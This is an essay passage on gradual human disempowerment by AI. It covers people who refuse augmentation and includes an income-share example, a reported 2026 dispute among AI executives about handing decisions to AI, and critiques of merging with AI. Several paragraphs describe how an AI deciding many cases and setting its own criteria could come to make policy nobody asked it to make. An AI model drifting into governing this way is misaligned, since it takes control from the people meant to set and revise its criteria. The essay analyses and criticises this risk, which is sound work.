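Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that slows the process, as if societies would slide into catastrophe without resisting. Some opposition is already visible. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But opposing a local data centre is much easier than giving up the advantages of AI at work.

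Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice their disempowerment and organise against it. They argue that companies which profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that a country which limits AI on its own may fall behind. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still prevent it. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition between countries, resistance in one country will not be enough.

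### People who refuse augmentation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that competitors will outpace those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a catch-22 in which people can either exercise their agency and get worse results or submit to the machine.

If augmentation made other people much richer, those who refused it would lose power as customers and workers long before they lost power as voters. Suppose everyone starts with the same income, 30% of people refuse augmentation, and the other 70% become ten times as rich. The refusers' share of total income falls from 30% to about 4%, although none of them has become poorer. They still have 30% of the votes.

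Votes might come to matter less too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared. If laws became too complicated for an unaided human to follow, people without implants would still depend on AI to tell them what they were voting on. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose cultures are thriving artistically but have little influence over the states around them. People who refuse implants could likewise have rich lives of their own but little say in anything else. They would have the best chance of securing legal protection while employers and governments still needed them.

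### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity will hand over authority and in many cases should. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less or not at all once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers.

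Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said earlier that people would really want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions, but would also want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reported in Newsweek.

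Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and AI that governs society. He supports many uses of the first kind but would slow or stop some, such as letting AI develop more powerful AI without enough human supervision. He opposes the second kind, and said neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination".

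Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks (2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

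Amodei's distinction works well when people agree on what it means to do a task well. Nearly everyone wants to survive the trip, so crash statistics can show that an AI is the better driver. The distinction works less well for questions that statistics can't settle, such as whether Mara ought to work on Sundays.

It works less well when many tasks add up. Deciding one person's claim for disability support is a task. If an AI decided every claim and developed its own criteria, it would be making policy, although nobody had asked it to govern. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined another case that is hard to classify, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. In both cases, as with Mara's 10,000 decisions, much depends on who sets the criteria and whether they can still revise them.

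People could also lose control while keeping all their formal powers. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. According to The Washington Times (2025), Altman similarly worried in July 2025 that people would come to rely on AI they could not understand, and that society could "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone intending harm. The tracing condition would then fail even though no AI formally held power.

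### Critics of the merge

Some technologists hope that merging with AI will keep people from being left behind. FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) recounts a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that humans and machines would conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species. Elon Musk has also backed technology that amplifies the brain, so that humans keep an advantage. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Ray Kurzweil says such changes continue what people have always done, because "we expand how we think".

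A merge would be an acceptable way to prevent this conflict only if the merged agents still acted on human values. If the hybrid behaved the same with Ines's brain in place of Mara's, even after Ines had set her own standards, the machine would have won the conflict and the merge would have hidden this.

Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would own the computers and who would be allowed to merge, and expects billionaires to keep everyone else out. That prediction is speculative, and implants might fall in price as phones did. But ownership would matter even if everyone could merge. A company that could update Mara's AI component might change her standards overnight, and she might wake up agreeing with the new ones.

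FAI's commentary raises a different worry, that mergers could combine many people into a few. It relies mostly on novels and films, but the effect on control is easy to work out. If 1,000 people merged into one agent and each had an equal say, each would have about as much influence as a single voter in a small town, and replacing any one of them would usually change very little. Unlike an outvoted resident of that town, though, a merged person could not live differently from the majority.
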